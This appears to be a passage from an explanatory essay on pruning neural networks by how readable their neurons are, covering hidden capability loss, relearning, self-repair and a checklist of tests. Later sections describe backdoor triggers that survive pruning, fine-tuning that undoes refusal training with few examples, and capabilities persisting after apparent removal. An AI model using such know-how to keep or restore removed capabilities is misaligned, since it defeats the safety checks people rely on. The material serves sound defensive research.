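3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings, and each group becomes one description.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each description up to five times. Each time it proposes eight versions, and the program keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activation.

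The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on text that wasn't used to write the descriptions. The team tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of 12 layers, four from each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

Even this modest gain could change which neurons get pruned. If the rule were to delete every neuron with a score below 0.5, then in 7 of the 12 layers an average neuron would be kept instead of deleted, even though only the wording of its description had changed.

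The scores don't show that splitting the descriptions helped, because the version without rewriting used the same splits. Some of the gain may also be due to chance. The program picks the best of many candidates, apparently by testing them on the same text used for the final score, so it will sometimes pick a description that happens to fit that text.

Liu and colleagues compared NeuronScope with an earlier describer using only five examples. One neuron's original description was about US cities, mostly ones with universities. NeuronScope gave that neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and the name of any town in the world. These overlap so much that the neuron may have only one function. The average of about five descriptions per neuron in Llama may therefore exaggerate how many unrelated things its neurons respond to.

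The Polysemanticity Index, which Gupta and Kumar used to find polysemantic neurons in an image classifier, multiplies three scores for a neuron's most activating image patches:

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Ŝ measures how cleanly the patches form groups, Q̂ measures how well the groups match the image classes, and D̂ measures how clearly each group fits one of 1,602 text prompts. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the level expected by chance, so a neuron at chance on all three has a product of 0.125.

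The method's rankings also depend heavily on the text encoder and the number of patches used. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated the text-prompt score for 200 neurons with a different version of CLIP's text encoder, the new and original rankings had a correlation of only about 0.21. Even using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 gave a ranking of the full index that correlated at only about 0.42 with the original.

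The baseline for Ŝ also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar say they calculated it by randomly rotating the vectors that represent the patches. A rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, so the groups should be just as clear as before. Yet they report that Ŝ separated real neurons from this baseline perfectly in the last block of layers. Either they used a different baseline from the one they describe, or the result has some other cause.

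### Parts that a model can lose at little cost

Some obscure parts of a language model may still be unimportant. *SparseGPT* (2023) removed at least half of the weights from models with up to 175 billion parameters, without retraining, and accuracy barely fell. Subramanian and colleagues cite another study that removed 30 to 50% of the weights from pretrained models without retraining. Pruning can do more damage to smaller models. When Borobia and colleagues removed half the weights from Llama 3.2 1B, its perplexity tripled.

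These are shares of weights, so they don't show how many neurons a model can lose. Some neurons may well be silent or redundant, but it doesn't follow that the uninterpretable ones are the best to remove.

The usual pruning criteria protect some of the important parts described above. Entropy neurons have large weights, so a method that removes the smallest weights would tend to keep them. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, partly in response to the discovery of unusually large activations in language models. Wanda favours keeping the weights that receive these activations. A readability score does not depend on the size of a neuron's weights or activations, so engineers who used it alone could delete a neuron that feeds a super weight as readily as one that never activates.

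## How pruning can hide or spare a capability

Pruning can destroy a useful capability that no test measures, or it can seem to remove an unwanted capability that the network still has, and in both cases the test results look fine.

### Rare losses in a good average

Suppose a language model takes a test of 10,000 questions, including five on each of 20 rare skills, such as reading Roman numerals. The model depends on one polysemantic neuron, whose function nobody can describe, for all 20 skills. An engineer prunes the neuron and fine-tunes the model. The model then answers 80 fewer of the 100 rare-skill questions correctly but 90 more of the others, so its accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points.

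Breaking the results down by skill might not reveal the problem. The pruned model loses about four of the five questions on each affected skill. If four answers change and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four will be losses one time in 16, so a test with hundreds of skills could produce many such results by chance. The total of 80 losses is far too large to be chance, but only someone who knew that these skills shared a neuron would think to add them up.

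Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that pruning real image classifiers caused concentrated losses in accuracy. They trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They tested whether the accuracy of each class had shifted relative to the average, and counted the images on which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned ones.

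| Change to the network | Accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant shift (of 1,000) | Images with a new majority prediction (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32 | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

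About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so the 68 that passed at 30% pruning mean little. But with half the weights removed, 170 classes shifted even though overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Some of these classes did better than average and others worse, and the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

The counts of affected images may overstate the effect of pruning. Storing the weights less precisely hardly changes a network, yet it changed the majority prediction for 2,019 images. This suggests that the networks are so evenly split on about 2,000 images that almost any change can tip the majority, and that only higher counts clearly reflect pruning. Many of the affected images were also poor tests. In a study with 85 participants, people judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of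 the others. But losing the ability to make fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of crab, is a real loss, and 44% of the affected images required such a distinction, compared with 9% of the others.

Pruning also made the networks less robust. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by about 5% of its original value on clean images, but by 40% on images with a type of grainy noise called shot noise. On images with altered brightness it fell by only 8%, so a robustness test that used only one kind of corruption could have missed most of the damage.

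The pruning in these networks removed small weights rather than unreadable neurons. In small language models, Borobia and colleagues found that rare SAE features survived weight pruning better than common ones, though the way they trained their SAEs may explain this. Pruning unreadable neurons could damage rare skills more than weight pruning does. If networks mix their less useful features together, as Dravid and colleagues propose, many rare skills depend on the neurons that are hardest to describe.

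### Relearning after pruning

Further training can bring back a capability that pruning seemed to remove. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) showed this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three small language models for three epochs to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half, and trained the models again on the same data.

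The performance measure was F1, which combines the share of names that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. In DistilBERT, pruning lowered F1 from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928.

The concept also moved to earlier layers. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT held 22% of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, more than any other layer. After pruning and retraining it held 9%, and the layer two before it held the most, at 20%. Part of this shift may be a direct result of the pruning, which removed neurons mostly from the late layers. Retraining also gave some surviving neurons a second function. The words that most activated one neuron had included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs they included "Bronze", "Egyptian", "Maltese" and "Malaysian",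 so the neuron's old description no longer covered what it did.

It is less clear that the capability had been hidden in the pruned model. DistilBERT may have learned the task again, since the retraining used about 15,000 labelled sentences per epoch, and two epochs is two-thirds of the original fine-tuning. Lo and colleagues didn't measure how quickly an equally damaged model would learn the task for the first time, so the experiment shows that pruning doesn't prevent relearning, but not how much knowledge survived.

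When Lo and colleagues removed the place-name neurons from DistilGPT2, F1 fell from 0.434 to 0.385. When they removed a random half of the neurons as a control, it fell from 0.443 to 0.219. They consider this expected because random neurons are unlikely to represent coherent concepts. But if the place-name neurons had been the most important ones for the task, removing them should have done more damage than removing neurons at random.

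In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to distinguish surviving knowledge from new learning. They used an artificial task in which each input is a string of 24 bits. The first six bits select one or more subtasks, and each subtask has its own three bits among the other 18. The network has to determine whether the selected subtasks' bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on all six subtasks and on two combined tasks, A and B, which each use three subtasks and so depend on nine bits.

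They then tried to remove B while keeping A. They ablated each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the loss on A, and pruned the neurons with the smallest effects first. After they had pruned as much as they could without permanently losing A, 1,000 steps of further training could often restore some of B. They say this is too few steps to learn a combined task from scratch. In a harder version that depended on 16 bits, none of 40 networks trained only on examples of the combined task learned it, even after two billion examples. The restored performance on B therefore probably came from parts of the network that pruning had left intact.

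The result varied between networks. In some, A and B used sufficiently different neurons that pruning for A removed B robustly. A more reliable method was to train the network on A with a penalty before pruning:

loss on A + λ · Σ_g √(Σ_i θ_i²)

Here g indexes the neurons, and the θ_i are the weights into and out of neuron g. The square root makes the penalty proportional to the overall size of a neuron's weights, so it keeps pushing them towards zero even when they are small, and can switch off whole neurons. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues couldn't restore B at any pruning level. The penalised training seems to have removed B, rather than the pruning that followed.

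### Self-repair without retraining

A capability can also survive because the rest of the network compensates immediately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output for other prompts.

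They compared two effects of a layer on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer contributes to the logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the damage should spread. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

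For example, suppose a layer adds 2 units to the logit of the correct answer, which leads the next-best answer by 1 unit. Without compensation, removing the layer would leave the correct answer 1 unit behind. If later layers restore 1.4 units, the correct answer loses only 0.6 and still leads by 0.4. An engineer who looked only at the removed layer's contribution would see it fall to zero and might conclude that the model had lost the fact.

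Later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less when an earlier layer had raised it less. McGrath and colleagues think that these late neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, since they respond to the model's own calculations. Like the neurons that regulate confidence, they could score poorly for readability while still doing something systematic.

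Like redundancy, self-repair can make ablation understate a part's importance. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from one model, so their results don't show how often this happens when someone removes a few neurons.

### When readable neurons hide other features

Pressure to make neurons readable can push some of the computation into a form that is harder to see. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic changed how the neurons in a language model respond to their inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual non-linear function, which treats each neuron separately, with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

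SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

A strong response in one neuron stays almost unchanged. With four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A response spread over two neurons shrinks, and (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). This should make the network more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

The change alone made neurons seem much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm after the new function restored the lost performance. LayerNorm also rescales the whole layer to a standard size. In the example, it turns the two patterns into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are equally large overall. The spread-out pattern was about a tenth as strong as the other where the researchers inspected the neurons, but it is just as strong when it reaches the rest of the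 network.

To measure readability, team members looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that 9-point rise is about one standard error, so there may have been no improvement.

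Elhage and colleagues suspected that other features had survived in the weak activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This is thin evidence, since it concerns one neuron and the person sorting the examples knew which were which. The recovery in performance is also consistent with their suspicion, because LayerNorm would again let the network use features spread over several neurons, but LayerNorm can improve training for other reasons.

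They later added a warning about their measure of readability. Further experiments had made them less confident that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation has one meaning overall, especially when someone designs a model to make its strongest activations readable.

Pruning by readability might create a similar pressure if engineers fine-tune the network after each of several rounds. Each round would delete the neurons that failed the readability test, and fine-tuning would use the remaining neurons to rebuild any lost features that still helped performance. A feature that returned as weak activity in a clearly labelled neuron could survive every later round. This is speculative. In DistilBERT, retraining did give a surviving neuron a second function, but the new function appeared among its strongest activations, so a new description of the neuron could have caught it.

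### Raising the share of explained neurons

Pruning can also make a network look better understood without anyone learning more about it. Suppose researchers can explain 400 of a network's 1,000 neurons, or 40%. If they remove 500 of the 600 unexplained neurons, they can explain 400 of the remaining 500, or 80%.

The higher figure isn't necessarily misleading. If the 500 neurons were dead, the smaller network does the same job and contains less that is unexplained. But if the researchers kept 100 unexplained neurons because removing any more would have reduced accuracy, the unexplained 20% could include some of the most important neurons in the network.

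A more informative test would fix every unexplained neuron at its average activation and report how well the network performs using only the explained ones. Deleting unexplained neurons would barely change this score, because the test already prevents them from carrying information about the input. The score would rise if researchers explained more of the neurons the network relies on.

A pruned network may also behave in ways the original did not, so testing only the original for safety is not enough.

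### Pruning as a safety measure

There is a reasonable argument for removing parts of a network that nobody can explain or that its intended task doesn't need. Casper's *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* (2023) recommends that models used in high-stakes settings have only the capabilities their application requires. A model that lacks everything else may avoid failures that nobody has anticipated. By contrast, removing a particular capability works only if someone already knows what to remove.

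Such narrowing might prevent failures like backdoors. An attacker who controls a network's training can make it behave normally except when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. If the backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary inputs never activate, removing inactive neurons could disable it even if no one knows the trigger.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested a defence that prunes a network and then fine-tunes it. The defence completely stopped most of the attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer. In a traffic-sign classifier, it reduced the success rate of an attack that aimed for any wrong answer from 99% to 29%. Against an attacker who expected pruning, it reduced the success rate from 90% to 37%. Fine-tuning alone worked equally well against that attacker, so pruning seems to have added little in this harder case.

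This supports removing neurons that ordinary inputs don't use, which is a different rule from removing neurons that nobody can describe. Both rules would remove dead neurons. But pruning by readability would also remove a neuron that the network uses constantly if it had no clear description, and it would keep one that responds only to yellow stickers, which the first rule would remove, because that neuron is easy to describe. If yellow stickers were the trigger, pruning by readability could therefore keep the backdoor, though someone reading the descriptions might notice it.

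Michaud and colleagues also tried to narrow a real language model. They pruned neurons from Llama 3.2 1B, keeping those that appeared most useful for predicting Python code, and then trained it further on Python, which restored the performance it had lost. Reaching a given level of Python performance this way took less data than training a small model from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model. But after a moderate number of training steps, removing random parts of the model worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least useful. The knowledge needed for Python therefore doesn't seem to be in a separate set of neurons, at least not one that their method could find.

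The experiment didn't test what the pruned model could do outside Python. The model might have become narrow, or it might have kept much of its other knowledge in neurons also used for Python. The experiment shows that a pruned model can regain a skill that engineers want to keep, but not whether the same model can quickly regain one they wanted to remove.

Relearning matters most when people outside the company that made the model can train it. Casper cites studies from 2023 in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of language models, in one case with as few as ten examples. The safety training had taught the models to refuse certain requests. Casper argues that such training supervises only a model's outward behaviour, so the underlying capability can remain. Pruning changes the inside of a model and might be harder to reverse, but in the artificial task it also left a usable remnant.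 Even if the company keeps the model private, its own later training could restore what it pruned.

Narrowing a model can also remove knowledge that would help it behave safely. A reader of Casper's post objects that a model trained without harmful information may be unable to recognise harm or protect itself against misuse.

The case for pruning as a safety measure is strongest when engineers choose which neurons to remove by testing what the intended task needs, then check how easily the removed capabilities return. Choosing neurons because they lack a description is a poor substitute for either test.

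### Checks for lost and hidden capabilities

The checks below would expose the failures described above.

| Possible failure | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The network has lost a rare skill | Compare its answers before and after pruning, sorted by how strongly each question activated the removed neurons | Losses cluster among the questions that activated them most |
| The network is less robust | Test it on several kinds of corrupted and unfamiliar input | Accuracy falls more than on ordinary input |
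| An unwanted capability would return quickly | Fine-tune the network on a few relevant examples, alongside a similar network that never had the capability | The pruned network learns much faster |
| Other parts still supply the capability | Ask for it in many ways, and train a probe on the network's internal activity | Some prompts succeed, or the probe finds the answers |
| Weak activations hide a feature | Describe the surviving neurons again, using examples from their whole activation range | Weak activations don't fit the description |
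| The pruned network behaves in a new way | Repeat the safety tests after pruning | The results differ from those before pruning |

In the example of the 20 rare skills, sorting the questions by the pruned neuron's activation would put most of the 100 affected ones at the top, where the losses would be obvious. Engineers have to record these activations before they prune. If few test questions activate the neuron, engineers can write new ones based on the training data that activated it.

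The relearning check requires comparing the pruned network with one that never had the capability. If the pruned network needs 200 examples to reach a certain score and the other needs 10,000, much of the capability has probably survived. If both need about 10,000, the pruning has removed most of what would make relearning easier, at least for this training method. Training a second large language model just for this comparison would be expensive. A cheaper way to evaluate a pruning method would be to teach a model some invented facts, prune it to remove them, and compare how fast it relearns them with how fast an untaught copy learns them.

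A discussion under Casper's post suggests a broader test using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Researchers would remove a model's knowledge of one subject at a time and test it on all 57. The score on the removed subject should fall to 25%, the level of guessing, and the other scores should stay the same. A score well below 25% would also be suspicious, because a model has to know something about the right answers to avoid them so consistently. The discussion also recommends checking with a probe, since a model can give wrong answers while its internal activity still contains the right ones.

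Ordinary test questions are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one input in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of containing it. Testers would need to search for inputs that change the network's behaviour, and failing to find any wouldn't rule out a backdoor.
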